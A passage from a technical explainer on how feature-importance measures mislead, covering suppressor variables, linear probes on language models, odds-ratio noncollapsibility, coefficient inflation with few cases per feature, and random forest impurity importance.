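Other measures also have this problem. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich et al., 2023) derives formulas for many explanation methods on a similar two-feature problem. The table lists the main ones.

| Method | What it computes | Credits the suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Loss of accuracy after shuffling a feature | Yes |
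| Partial dependence plot | Average prediction when every case gets the same value of a feature | Yes |
| SHAP value | A feature's share of one prediction | Yes |
| LIME | Weights of a simple linear model fitted to the classifier's outputs around one case | Yes |
| Counterfactual explanation | Smallest change to a case that would alter its predicted class | Yes |
| Marginal plot | Average prediction among the cases that have a given value of a feature | No |
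| FIRM (feature importance ranking measure) | Standard deviation of that average across the feature's values | No |
| Activation pattern | Covariance of a feature with the model's output | No |

In Haufe's example, shuffling x₂ raises the error rate from 1.0% to 11.9%. A model without x₂ has an error rate of 6.9%, which is lower because the shuffled values add noise instead of cancelling it. x₂ therefore has a high permutation importance even though it is unrelated to the class. SHAP values have the same problem for single predictions. If SHAP treats the features as independent, it attributes 5.5 log-odds to x₂ when x₂ is one standard deviation above its mean.

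The methods that give the suppressor no credit all use the cases as they occur, with the correlation between the features intact. However, a version of SHAP that takes the correlation into account still credits the suppressor, and its value for x₂ then also depends on x₁. Shapley values can also divide up R², the share of variance that a model explains. The suppressor then gets exactly zero if the analyst reuses one fitted model for every subset of features, but not if the analyst fits a new model to each subset.

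In an earlier benchmark, Wilming and colleagues tested such methods on simulated 8 × 8 images with the same layout of signal and distractor. They scored each method by how well it separated pixels related to the class from unrelated ones, with 0.5 as chance and 1 as perfect. When the signal was strong enough for near-perfect classification, the activation pattern and FIRM scored close to 1, LIME and permutation importance scored around 0.6, and SHAP was in between.

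These results concern linear models, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) ext
ends the correction to nonlinear ones. In the paper's small example, the class depends on whether two hidden signals have the same sign. Two features each contain one of the signals plus or minus a shared disturbance, and a third feature contains only the disturbance. The best classifier uses the third feature to remove the disturbance from the other two. LIME, a variant of SHAP and the model's gradient all give the third feature substantial importance.

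PatternLocal begins with a local linear explanation such as LIME. It then measures how each feature varies with the output of that explanation across training cases near the one being explained. This is a local version of the activation pattern, and in the example it gives the third feature a score of almost exactly zero. The neighbourhood has to be fairly wide, because the derivation assumes that the features have the same covariances near the case as in the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood the correlations largely disappear, and the pattern becomes nearly the same as the original weights.

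Gjølbye and colleagues also tested PatternLocal on images of simple shapes and on brain scans with artificial lesions. On the nonlinear shape tasks, it generally identified the relevant pixels better than the other explanation methods. But on the task with shifted and rotated shapes in correlated noise, it did no better than two edge-detection filters, and sometimes worse. Edge detectors do not use the classifier, so a method can score well on part of the benchmark by finding sharp outlines without explaining a model. PatternLocal also needs representative training data near each case, which a hospital may be unable to share.

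### What the weight gets right

One could defend the coefficients by arguing that the model does use x₂, so the weight describes the model correctly and is wrong only as a description of the data. Wilming and colleagues make the same distinction but hold that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically related to the class, because people usually assume such a relation when told that a feature is important.

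The definition is debatable because it considers each feature on its own. Both tosses in the two-coin example would be unimportant under it, and it ignores the information x₂ carries about the class once x₁ is known. A hospital deciding which measurements its classifier needs should use the weight here rather than the activation pattern, because removing x₂ would raise the error rate almost sevenfold. But the usefulness of x₂ to the classifier does not justify the claim that x₂ is related to the disease, and readers of a published ranking are likely to conclude that it is.

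Another reply is that strong suppressors may be rare in practice. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, object that Haufe's examples are specific cases with weak signals. They took recordings from 38 electrodes in the brain of one resting epilepsy patient and divided the recordings into two invented conditions. They added an artificial signal to some electrodes in one condition, varying the signal's strength and the number of electrodes. They then trained two kinds of linear classifier. Electrodes without a signal seldom reached the top ten, and false positives occurred mainly when the signal was weak. Testing each electrode separately also produced false positives, but when the signal was strong.

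This is reasonable evidence that the worst case is not the usual one, but the noise came from one patient, and neither classifier was a logistic regression. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda acknowledge that researchers cannot easily tell how strong or widespread the signal is in their own data. Haufe and colleagues found a large difference between filters and patterns in real recordings. They extracted five brain rhythms from a five-minute scalp recording and tested whether a single brain source could explain each of them. A single source fitted the patterns almost perfectly (correlations of 0.96 to 0.98) but the filters poorly (0.27 to 0.56). That analysis did not involve a classifier, so it does not show how often a feature without a signal would rank first.

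### Linear probes on language models

Language models provide a larger test, with thousands of correlated features. Researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier that is often a logistic regression, on a model's internal activations to detect a concept, such as whether a statement is true. The probe's weights form a direction in activation space, which researchers often interpret as the model's representation of the concept. Another way to get a direction is to subtract the average activation of one class from that of the other.

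Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compared logistic regression with the difference of class means on LLaMA-2 models, which are now old. They argued that when another concept's direction overlaps with the direction of truth, logistic regression tilts away from the direction of truth because this reduces interference from the other concept. They also proved that, with unlimited data and equal covariances in both classes, logistic regression finds the inverse covariance matrix times the difference of means. This formula gives (1, 2) in Haufe's example.

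They then added each direction to the model's activations while it processed false statements and measured how far its answers moved towards "true". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "true" as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, with probes trained on statements about cities, the logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference of means scored 0.77. The two kinds of probe were about equally accurate as classifiers. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were much closer, at 0.55 and 0.58.

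A strong effect does not prove that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark also computed a difference of means between likely and unlikely text that contained no true or false statements. That direction scored 0.70 in the smaller model, possibly because likely statements in the test set were usually true.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured how much weights and patterns differ in newer models. They copied internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, then trained 150 logistic regression probes to predict which states would produce the correct answer. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its activation pattern was 0.30 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B, which corresponds to angles of more than 70 degrees between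 the two directions.

The weights were also less stable than the patterns. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times on overlapping sets of questions and compared the two most different versions. The median cosine between the two versions' weights was 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in the other, while the median for the patterns was 0.99. The patterns also had a median cosine of 0.99 with the difference of class means. This agreement is not independent evidence for the pattern, because the pattern and the difference of class means are mathematically the same for a least-squares classifier and should be close for logistic regression.

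Some researchers still treat the two directions as interchangeable. For example, the 2025 paper *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* describes probe directions as approximately the difference between class means. This generally requires activations to be uncorrelated and have equal variances, which is far from true of the activations in the models that Mehrafarin and Konstas studied.

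The better direction depends on the purpose. The tilt of the logistic regression is an advantage for detecting a concept, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that the tilted direction can separate the classes better than the difference of means. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) recommends the difference of means for specifying the concept itself. The same paper describes a family of directions that runs smoothly from the filter to the pattern. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background tends to match the type of bird, results improved steadily as the direction moved towards the pattern.

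## How omitted variables and small samples change the coefficients

Leaving a relevant variable out of a linear regression changes the coefficients of features correlated with it. Logistic regression has the same problem, but its coefficients also shrink when the missing variable is uncorrelated with every feature in the model. Statisticians call this noncollapsibility, meaning that an odds ratio can be the same in every subgroup but different in the whole population.

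### Shrinkage without correlation

Kuha and Mills (2017), in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, demonstrate this with counts from an invented population of 300 men and 300 women. The table gives the number of successes if nobody received a treatment and if everybody did.

| Group | Successes without treatment | Successes with treatment | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 150 of 300 | 200 of 300 | 2.00 |
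| Women | 60 of 300 | 100 of 300 | 2.00 |
| Everyone | 210 of 600 | 300 of 600 | 1.86 |

Treatment is unrelated to sex here, because each row compares the same people with and without treatment. A logistic regression that includes sex would give treatment a coefficient of 0.69, the logarithm of 2. Leaving out sex would lower the coefficient to 0.62. In a second example, the odds ratio is 2.33 for men and 2.67 for women but 2.27 for everyone combined, which is lower than both.

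This happens because the population's success rate is an average of probabilities, not of log-odds. Men and women start from different rates, so their S-shaped probability curves lie side by side. The average of the two curves rises more gradually than either one, so its coefficient is smaller.

Mood, in *Logistic Regression*, a widely cited article for sociologists, derives the approximate size of the shrinkage. The derivation gives each person an unobserved propensity y*, and the outcome occurs when y* is above zero:

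y* = a + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + e

If the error e follows the standard logistic distribution, which has variance π²/3 (about 3.29), this is exactly the logistic regression model. The data don't determine the scale of y*, because doubling every term on the right would not change any outcome. Logistic regression sets the scale by fixing the error variance at 3.29.

Now leave out x₂, and assume it is uncorrelated with x₁. The term β₂x₂ becomes part of the error, whose variance rises to 3.29 + β₂² var(x₂). The model still sets this variance to 3.29, which amounts to dividing the whole equation by the ratio of the true standard deviation to the assumed one. The coefficient of x₁ becomes:

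b₁ = β₁ × √(3.29 / (3.29 + β₂² var(x₂)))

The formula is approximate because the enlarged error no longer has a logistic distribution. Mood checked it with 1,000 simulated datasets of 10,000 cases each. Both features had a standard deviation of 1, and the true coefficient of x₁ was 1.

| Coefficient of the omitted variable | Average estimate for x₁ |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.61 |

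With both features in the model, the average estimate for x₁ was 1.00 every time. The formula predicts 0.88 for the second row and 0.67 for the third, so it somewhat understates the shrinkage.

In another of Mood's artificial datasets, IQ and sex both affect university entry but are uncorrelated with each other. The coefficient of IQ was 0.80 without sex in the model and 0.99 with it, but at every level of IQ, the average predicted probability of entry was almost the same in both models. A researcher used to linear regression might wrongly conclude from the change in the coefficient that sex had been masking part of the effect of IQ.

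The shrinkage is weaker for uncommon outcomes. In two similar datasets that omitted a variable with a coefficient of 2, Mood's estimate was 0.63 when half the cases were positive and 0.69 when 14% were. The shrinkage nearly disappears if the outcome is rare in every subgroup, because odds and probabilities are then almost equal. A low overall death rate in a hospital does not guarantee this, since the sickest patients may still have a high risk.

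### What survives in a ranking

An omitted variable that is unrelated to the other features shrinks all their coefficients by about the same factor, so their order stays the same. In the invented hospital model, the standardised coefficients were 0.60 for age, 0.35 for creatinine and 0.17 for the diagnosis flag. Suppose these three features are uncorrelated, and the model omits a severity score that is unrelated to them and has a standard deviation of 1 and a coefficient of 1. Mood's formula then gives coefficients of 0.53, 0.31 and 0.15.

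The order of the coefficients can change if the omitted severity score has a correlation of 0.4 with creatinine. Creatinine then partly stands in for severity, and its coefficient rises by 0.4 × 1 to 0.75 before any shrinkage. After shrinkage it is about 0.67, compared with 0.54 for age, so creatinine now ranks first. The same change would occur in linear regression. Researchers can rarely rule it out, because they can't check how a variable they never measured correlates with the others.

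Comparisons between separate models are less reliable. If two hospitals fit models with the same features, and creatinine has the same effect on every patient in both, all the coefficients will still be closer to zero in the hospital where unmeasured severity varies more. The scale of the coefficients can also change between years, or when a researcher adds a feature to an existing model. However, Mood notes that if a coefficient moves towards zero when a variable is added, the change of scale cannot be the reason, because it moves coefficients away from zero.

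In a later article also called *Logistic regression*, Mood (2017) measured how much this matters in real data on biochemists' careers. The models predicted whether assistant professors received tenure. With other features included, the coefficient per published article was 0.074 for men and 0.034 for women. Paul Allison had suggested in 1999 that such a gap could arise merely because unmeasured factors affect women's careers more than men's.

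Mood tested this by splitting each coefficient into parts:

b ≈ AME / (p̄(1 − p̄)(1 − R²))

AME is the average marginal effect, the average change in predicted probability per unit of the feature. p̄ is the share of positive cases, and R² is the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains. R² was 0.181 for men and 0.108 for women. Raising the women's R² to the men's would increase their coefficient only from 0.034 to 0.037, closing less than 8% of the gap between the men's and women's coefficients. The gap came mainly from the difference in AME, since an extra article raised the probability of tenure by 0.7 percentage points for men and 0.3 for women.

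The distortion was larger when Mood compared two models of the same men. Adding the other features lowered the coefficient for articles from 0.102 to 0.074, a drop of 27%. Correcting for the larger model's higher R² increased the drop to 36%.

Average marginal effects are a better basis for such comparisons. In one of Mood's simulations, adding an uncorrelated variable raised a coefficient from 0.626 to 1.005, while the average marginal effect went from 0.143 to 0.142. However, the average marginal effect still changes if the added variable is correlated with the feature. In *Marginal and Conditional Confounding Using Logits*, Karlson, Popham and Holm (2021) propose a way to measure that change using either only population-averaged odds ratios or only odds ratios conditional on the other variables.

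### Whether the smaller coefficient is wrong

Buis (2015), in *Logistic regression*, a reply to Mood, argues that there is little to correct. A probability expresses how likely an event seems given certain information, so adding a relevant feature to a model produces a different probability rather than a better estimate of the same one. The new probabilities can lie closer to 0 and 1, which allows each feature to have a larger effect, so the odds ratios should grow. Buis agrees that comparing coefficients between models with different features is a problem, but defends comparisons between groups. If men's careers are more predictable than women's, a larger odds ratio for men describes that difference accurately.

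Norton (2012) also argues in *Log Odds and Ends* that every odds ratio is conditional on its data and model, and that no single correct one exists. But Norton goes further and concludes that this makes comparisons with other results difficult or impossible.

Kuha and Mills criticise the focus on an unobserved propensity. If the outcome is death, researchers usually want to know about death itself, and a hidden scale behind it may not exist. Kuha and Mills examined 84 articles that cited Mood and analysed a binary outcome. None explicitly distinguished the outcome from an underlying propensity, and in only 17% could such a propensity plausibly have been of interest. On their view, the odds ratio of 1.86 in the table is correct for men and women together.

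Mood concedes much of this in a 2017 article, which derives the problem without a hidden propensity and attributes it to how researchers interpret odds ratios, not to the model. Little disagreement about the mathematics remains, but interpretation is the main concern for published rankings. A clinician who sees a larger odds ratio for creatinine at one hospital will probably conclude that high creatinine is more dangerous there, which the odds ratio alone cannot support.

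Even within one study, the meaning of an odds ratio depends on the type of model. The tutorial *Hospital-level associations with 30-day patient mortality after cardiac surgery* explains that a multilevel model, which gives each hospital its own baseline risk, compares patients within the same hospital. A marginal model compares patients across all hospitals, so the two models can give different odds ratios for the same feature.

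### Too few cases for the number of features

Having many features relative to the number of cases instead inflates the coefficients, because the model overfits and separates the training classes more sharply than it should.

Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, calculated how much coefficients are inflated when there are few cases per feature, and confirmed the result in simulations. With 4,000 cases, 800 independent features and true log-odds with a variance of 5, the estimated coefficients were centred on 1.499 times their true values. With 10 cases per feature instead of 5, the factor was 1.168. A factor of 1.499 alone turns a true risk of 80% into a predicted risk of 89%.

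*The asymptotic distribution of the MLE in high-dimensional logistic models* (Zhao, Sur and Candès, 2022) extended the theory to correlated, normally distributed features. The inflation factor is still the same for every coefficient, which preserves their ranking, but the estimates also contain extra noise that changes it. This noise is greatest for features that the others predict well. In the simulation with 800 features, the estimates for features with no effect varied about 1.8 times as much as classical theory predicts, and nearly 11% of them had a p-value below 5%.

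One of Sur and Candès's simulations had 200 features with effects of equal size and 600 with no effect. Their theory implies that if the features were ranked by coefficient size, about 26 of the top 200 would have no effect. Classical theory would predict about 14.

Sur and Candès also reject the common rule that 10 events per feature are enough, where events are cases in the rarer class. Their simulations do not test this rule directly. About half of the simulated cases were positive, so 10 cases per feature meant only about 5 events per feature. However, their theory implies that some inflation remains at any fixed ratio of features to cases. This inflation should be small in the polyp study, which had 2,437 patients and five features in its final model.

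In the extreme case, a weighted sum of the features separates the training classes perfectly. The likelihood keeps rising as the coefficients grow, so no finite estimate exists. With many features that carry no signal, perfect separation occurs below about two cases per feature, and a stronger signal raises that threshold. Linear probes with thousands of activations can easily separate their training classes perfectly. A penalty keeps the weights finite, but their size then depends on the strength of the penalty.

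For data short of that point, Sur and Candès offer a correction called ProbeFrontier. It draws ever smaller subsamples until the classes become separable, then uses the subsample size at which this happens to estimate the signal strength and, from that, the inflation factor. Zhao and colleagues tested the method on simulated genetic data with 5,000 cases and 1,454 features, and it gave nearly correct p-values. Yadlowsky, Yun and colleagues developed a faster version in *SLOE*. Dividing every coefficient by the same factor improves the predicted risks but doesn't change the ranking.

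### One table, several kinds of effect

Even with enough cases and no important variable missing, the coefficients in one model can answer different causal questions. The second table of a medical paper often lists adjusted odds ratios for all the features. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, named the mistake of interpreting them all as the same kind of effect. Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke, with these assumed causes:

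- Age affects smoking, HIV infection and stroke.
- Smoking affects HIV infection and stroke.
- HIV infection affects stroke.

A logistic regression with all three features gives the total effect of HIV, because it adjusts for both common causes. The smoking coefficient gives only the direct effect of smoking, because the model holds HIV fixed and so excludes any effect through infection. The age coefficient excludes any effect through smoking or HIV. If a decade of ageing adds 0.2 to the log-odds directly and 0.3 through the other two features, the table will show 0.2. Age may then rank below HIV even if age has the larger total effect.

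An unmeasured variable can bias some coefficients and not others. Suppose some trait increases both smoking and the risk of stroke. The coefficient of HIV is still valid, because the trait is linked to HIV only through smoking, which the model includes. But the coefficient of smoking contains part of the trait's effect. The coefficient of age is also biased, although age and the trait are unrelated in the population. If older people are more likely to smoke, a young smoker is more likely than an old one to have the trait. Comparing people with the same smoking status therefore makes being young look riskier than it is.

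*Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy* illustrates the problem using data on 2,963,888 births in California and says that such tables remain common. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a guide for stroke researchers, advises against reporting the adjustment coefficients at all. This advice is sensible for a study of one exposure, but a classifier usually has no main exposure, and its coefficients still describe how it weighs its features.

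Westreich and Greenland suggest fitting a separate model to estimate each feature's total effect. The model for HIV would include all three features, the model for smoking would include smoking and age, and the model for age would include only age. If the assumed causes are right and no unmeasured trait confounds the estimates, all three would be total effects, and ranking them would compare causes. The ranking would not describe any one classifier, because each effect comes from a different model.

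## How a random forest's mean decrease in impurity is computed

A random forest has no coefficients, so mean decrease in impurity (MDI) scores its features by the splits in its trees.

### How the algorithm grows a tree

The n cases drawn at random for a tree form its first node, called the root. The algorithm then picks a few features at random as candidates for the first split. By default, scikit-learn's *RandomForestClassifier* sets the number of candidates to the square root of the number of features, which gives 4 candidates for 16 features. *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest* (2025) calls the number of candidates the major tuning parameter of the method.

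For each numeric candidate feature, the algorithm sorts the cases in the node by value and tries a threshold halfway between each pair of neighbouring values. A node with 50 different ages has 49 possible thresholds. Li and Melikechi (2026) point out in *Just add noise* that a categorical feature with L levels has at most 2^(L−1) − 1 possible splits, which is one for a yes/no feature and 15 for a feature with five levels. Louppe describes a shortcut for two classes. If the levels are sorted by their share of positive cases, the best split always cuts this order at a single point, so only 4 of the 15 splits for a five-level feature need checking.

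The algorithm compares the splits by a measure of impurity, usually the Gini index:

G = Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)

Here pₖ is the share of class k in the node. With two classes and a share p of positive cases, the index equals 2p(1 − p). It is 0 when all cases belong to one class and 0.5 when the classes are equally common. Louppe interprets the index as how often a random case from the node would get the wrong label if the label were drawn at random according to the node's class shares.

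A split sends n_L of a node's n_t cases to the left and n_R to the right. The decrease in impurity is:

ΔG = G(node) − (n_L/n_t) G(left) − (n_R/n_t) G(right)

The algorithm keeps the split with the largest decrease in impurity among all candidate features and thresholds. It then repeats the procedure in both new nodes, drawing new candidate features for each. It stops splitting a node when all its cases belong to the same class or no feature can separate them. Users can also limit the depth of the tree or the size of its nodes, but scikit-learn grows full trees by default.

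### A tree with two splits

Suppose a tree is grown on 100 patients, 50 of whom are ill. It splits first on fever, then splits the patients with fever by age.

| Node | Patients | Ill | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 100 | 50 | 0.500 |
| No fever | 50 | 10 | 0.320 |
| Fever | 50 | 40 | 0.320 |
| Fever, older | 30 | 28 | 0.124 |
| Fever, younger | 20 | 12 | 0.480 |

The fever split lowers the impurity from 0.5 to 0.32, a decrease of 0.18. After the age split, the average impurity of the two new groups is 0.6 × 0.124 + 0.4 × 0.480 = 0.267, so the decrease is 0.32 − 0.267 = 0.053. Only half the patients reach the age split, so its decrease has a weight of 0.5. Age therefore scores 0.027 and fever 0.18. Dividing both by their total of 0.207 gives normalised scores of 0.87 for fever and 0.13 for age.

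The age split does not change any predicted class. Before the split, the tree predicts illness for all 50 patients with fever and is wrong about 10 of them. After it, the tree still predicts illness in both groups and is wrong about 2 patients in one and 8 in the other, which is the same total. If impurity were simply the error rate, age would therefore score zero. With the Gini index, age scores above zero because the split separates a group in which 93% are ill from one in which 60% are, a difference that a later split could use.

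For two classes, the decrease can also be written in a shorter form:

ΔG = 2 × w_L × w_R × (p_L − p_R)²

w_L and w_R are the shares of the node's cases that go left and right, and p_L and p_R are the shares of ill patients in the two groups. For fever, this is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.18. The product of w_L and w_R is small when one group is small, so a rare feature cannot score highly on a single split at the root. Suppose that 2 of the 100 patients have a sign that occurs only in ill patients. Splitting on it would lower the impurity by just 0.010, less than age contributes, although a doctor who saw the sign could be certain of the diagnosis. Standardised coefficients put rare features at a similar disadvantage.

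### From one tree to the forest

Breiman's score for a forest averages these sums over all T trees:

MDI(feature) = (1/T) Σ over trees Σ over nodes split on the feature (n_t/n) ΔG

Suppose fever is not among the candidate features at the root of a second tree, and that tree's scores are 0.10 for fever and 0.08 for age. The averages over both trees are 0.14 for fever and 0.053 for age, which normalise to 0.72 and 0.28. A real forest has far more trees, 100 by default in scikit-learn.

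The 1984 book on decision trees by Breiman and colleagues defined importance differently, because a single tree may never use a feature that is nearly as good as another. At each node, they credited a feature with the impurity decrease from its best surrogate split, which is the split on that feature that most closely imitates the one used. Forests do not use surrogates, but their random choice of candidate features gives the second-best feature a chance to be used. Louppe notes that this does not entirely remove the problem.

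Some programs leave the scores unnormalised and weight each node by its number of cases instead of its share of them, which would give 18 for fever and 2.7 for age in the first tree. If there are two classes and nodes are weighted by share, the scores of all features add up to at most 0.5. The score of 89.83 for age in the polyp study must therefore be on another scale, probably the one based on numbers of cases.

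Normalised scores are easier to read but don't show how much the splits lowered the impurity in total. A tree whose splits lowered it by only 0.018 and 0.0027 would have the same normalised scores of 0.87 and 0.13, although it would hardly separate ill patients from healthy ones. Because normalised scores sum to 1, their size also depends on the number of features. A score of 0.05 is high in a model with 100 features, where the average is 0.01, but low in a model with five, where the average is 0.2.

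### What the score leaves out

MDI doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the predicted risk. The formula squares the difference between p_L and p_R, so fever would have the same score if instead 10 of the 50 patients with fever and 40 of the 50 without it were ill, whereas its logistic regression coefficient would change sign. A feature can also raise the predicted risk in one part of a tree and lower it in another, and both splits add to its score.

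The MDI score also has no unit that a clinician can use. The raw score of 0.18 is a decrease in Gini impurity, and the normalized score of 0.87 is a share of the total decrease across all features. In the example, 80% of patients with fever are ill, compared with 20% of the others, which gives an odds ratio of 16. A doctor could use the percentages or the odds ratio when talking to a patient, but neither can be recovered from the MDI score alone.

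Finally, MDI measures how well each split works on the same cases the algorithm used to choose it, with no test on new cases. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020) calls this a substantial shortcoming that can lead to severe overfitting. Suppose that among new patients with fever, 24 of 30 older and 16 of 20 younger ones are ill. Both shares are 80%, so the age split would not help separate ill patients from healthy ones, but its contribution to MDI would still be 0.027.

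Permutation importance can be computed on cases that were not used to train the forest. scikit-learn's *Feature importances with a forest of trees* compares it with MDI on 1,000 artificial cases with ten features, only the first three of which are informative about the class. Both measures rank these three highest. MDI took 0.006 seconds and permutation importance 0.486 seconds, but MDI was less likely to give a useless feature a score of zero. The example is easy because all ten features are numeric and none duplicates another.

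### Why a change of units has no effect

Converting creatinine from mg/dL to µmol/L multiplies every value by 88.4, which keeps the patients in the same order. Each threshold in the old unit has a counterpart in the new one that produces the same two groups. With the same random draws, every decrease in impurity therefore stays the same, and so does MDI. The logistic regression coefficient, by contrast, depends on the unit.

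The argument works for any strictly monotone transformation, meaning one that preserves or reverses the order of all values. A researcher can take the logarithm of creatinine without affecting its MDI, whereas doing so in a logistic regression would change the model. The forest's predictions may still change slightly. If two neighbouring training values are 1 and 4 mg/dL, the threshold is 2.5 on the original scale but equivalent to 2 on the logarithmic scale. A new patient with a value of 2.2 would be below the first threshold but above the second.

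Rounding a feature or cutting it into categories merges values and so removes thresholds where a tree could split. For example, age as a number has many possible thresholds, but a yes-or-no feature for "56.5 or over" has only one.

### What MDI estimates under favourable conditions

For a long time, researchers used MDI without knowing what quantity it estimates. Scornet addresses this for regression, where the outcome is a number and impurity is the variance of that number within a node.

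The impurity decreases in a tree add up to the root's impurity minus the average impurity of the leaves, because each split replaces the impurity of one node with the average impurity of two smaller ones. In the fever tree, the root's impurity is 0.5 and the leaves' average is 0.293, so the features' scores add up to 0.207, or 41% of the original impurity. In regression, the corresponding percentage is the tree's R² on the training data, the share of variance explained. *Local MDI+* (2025) builds on this link with R² to score features for individual cases.

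This sum holds for any tree and any data. How the total should be divided among the features is a harder question, and Scornet answers it under these conditions:

- The outcome is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, plus normally distributed noise.
- The features are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.
- The trees stop at a fixed depth, so that every leaf still contains many cases.

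If features are independent and their effects are additive, the MDI of each feature gets arbitrarily close to the variance of that feature's own function, given enough data and deep enough trees. This is because a split on one feature leaves the variance due to the others unchanged. If features are correlated or interact, there is no natural way to divide the variance among them.

In a linear model, the score converges to the squared coefficient divided by 12, because a feature spread evenly from 0 to 1 has a variance of 1/12. For the outcome 4x₁ + 2x₂ plus noise, the first split is on x₁ at 0.5 and lowers the variance by 1. Halving the range of x₁ again in both groups removes another 0.25, the next round removes 0.0625, and the sum approaches 1.33, which is 4²/12. For x₂, the rounds remove 0.25, 0.0625 and so on, for a total of 0.33. The normalised scores are 0.8 for x₁ and 0.2 for x₂.

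A coefficient twice as large thus gives a score four times as large. If three such features had standardised coefficients of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.17, their normalised MDI scores would be about 0.70, 0.24 and 0.06. The order is the same, but the first feature would look far more dominant in a bar chart of the MDI scores than in one of the coefficients.

The result also means that Greenland's objection to standardised coefficients applies to MDI. The score depends on a feature's spread in the sample, though not on its unit. In the hospital that admits only patients aged 70 to 80, a linear effect of age would explain about 4% as much variance as in the first hospital.

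Under the same conditions, permutation importance estimates twice the same variance, so the two measures should rank the features in the same order. All trees also converge to the same scores, and averaging many of them only makes the estimates steadier.

### How far the result reaches

The third condition conflicts with common practice. Scornet insists that researchers must not compute MDI from fully grown trees, whose scores also reflect noise in the data, but scikit-learn grows such trees by default. A researcher could fit a second, shallower forest just for the scores, but they would then describe a different model from the one that makes the predictions. The proof also gives no rate of convergence, so researchers can't use it to work out how deep the trees should be for a given number of cases.

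Scornet's proof does not cover classifiers either. To divide the total among the features, it relies on their effects adding up, and Scornet writes that this framework has no equivalent in classification. The sum from root to leaves does hold for both regression and classification trees. For an outcome coded as 0 or 1, the Gini index is exactly twice the variance, so both kinds of tree choose the same splits.

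In logistic regression, effects add up on the log-odds scale, but trees work with shares of cases, which are probabilities. In the hospital model, the diagnosis flag raises a risk of 50% by far more percentage points than a risk of 2%, so its effect on the probability depends on the other features, even if the features are independent. Where most risks are in the middle range, the curve relating log-odds to probability is nearly straight, and Scornet's result may still be a fair approximation.

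### An earlier result for randomised trees

In 2013, Louppe, Wehenkel and colleagues proved a result that does apply to classification, in *Understanding variable importances in forests of randomized trees*. It assumes categorical features, unlimited data and infinitely many totally randomised trees. Each node in such a tree splits on a feature chosen purely at random from those not yet used above it, with one branch for each of that feature's categories. Splitting continues until every branch has used all the features. Growing trees in full does no harm here, because unlimited data leave plenty of cases in every leaf.

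For p features, the score of a feature X is then:

MDI(X) = average over k = 0, …, p − 1 of [average over all sets B of k other features of I(X; class | B)]

I(X; class | B) is the information X adds about the class once the features in B are known. Averaging this information over all orders in which features can be added gives the same formula, so these scores are calculated in the same way as SHAP values, but for information instead of a prediction. The scores add up to all the information the features contain about the class. A feature scores zero only if it adds nothing to any combination of other features, and including such a feature does not change the other scores. The formula measures impurity by entropy, but Louppe and colleagues show that these properties of irrelevant features also hold for the Gini index.

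In the example of the two coins, the first split removes no impurity and the second removes all 0.5. Each coin is the second split in half of the trees, so both have an importance of 0.25, although neither toss alone helps to predict the class.

Ordinary forests choose the best of several candidates at each node, so they are not totally randomised. Louppe and colleagues measured the difference this makes on a digital display that forms the digits 0 to 9 from seven lights. The class is the digit, and each light is an on-or-off feature. The table gives the scores in bits for different numbers of candidates per node.

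| Light | Digits in which it is on | 1 candidate (totally random) | 2 candidates | 7 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower left | 4 | 0.658 | 0.731 | 0.835 |
| Upper left | 6 | 0.583 | 0.663 | 0.799 |
| Middle | 7 | 0.543 | 0.525 | 0.412 |
| Upper right | 8 | 0.532 | 0.512 | 0.475 |
| Top | 8 | 0.414 | 0.362 | 0.306 |
| Bottom | 7 | 0.368 | 0.385 | 0.372 |
| Lower right | 9 | 0.221 | 0.140 | 0.120 |

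The total is 3.321 bits in every column, enough to identify one of ten digits, but its division among the lights changes. With two candidates, the number the square-root rule gives for seven features, the bottom light overtakes the top one. With seven, the upper right light also overtakes the middle one. The data contain no noise, so these changes come entirely from the number of candidates, which is a setting of the algorithm. With more candidates, the trees use the best lights near the root more often, and the weaker lights are credited only with reducing the impurity that remains.

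Louppe and colleagues still defend choosing the best candidate when data are limited. A real dataset is too small to measure what each feature adds to every combination of the others, so they consider it pragmatic to favour the features that look most promising, even if this biases the scores.

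## Why impurity importance favours features with many distinct values

The result by Louppe and colleagues that an uninformative feature has an MDI of zero assumes unlimited data. In a dataset of ordinary size, such a feature scores above zero, and the score tends to rise with its cardinality, the number of distinct values it takes. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* gives the example of a random forest that predicts survival on the Titanic from age, sex, ticket class and passenger ID. The ID gets a sizeable importance score, even if the IDs are first shuffled among the passengers.

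### Five features, at most one of them useful

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, measured the bias in a simulation that later researchers have often copied. They ran the simulation 1,000 times. Each dataset had 120 cases, two classes, one continuous feature and four categorical features with 2, 4, 10 and 20 equally likely levels.

In the null case, the mean Gini importance was much higher for the continuous feature and for the features with many levels. None of the features was related to the class, so their average scores should have been equal.

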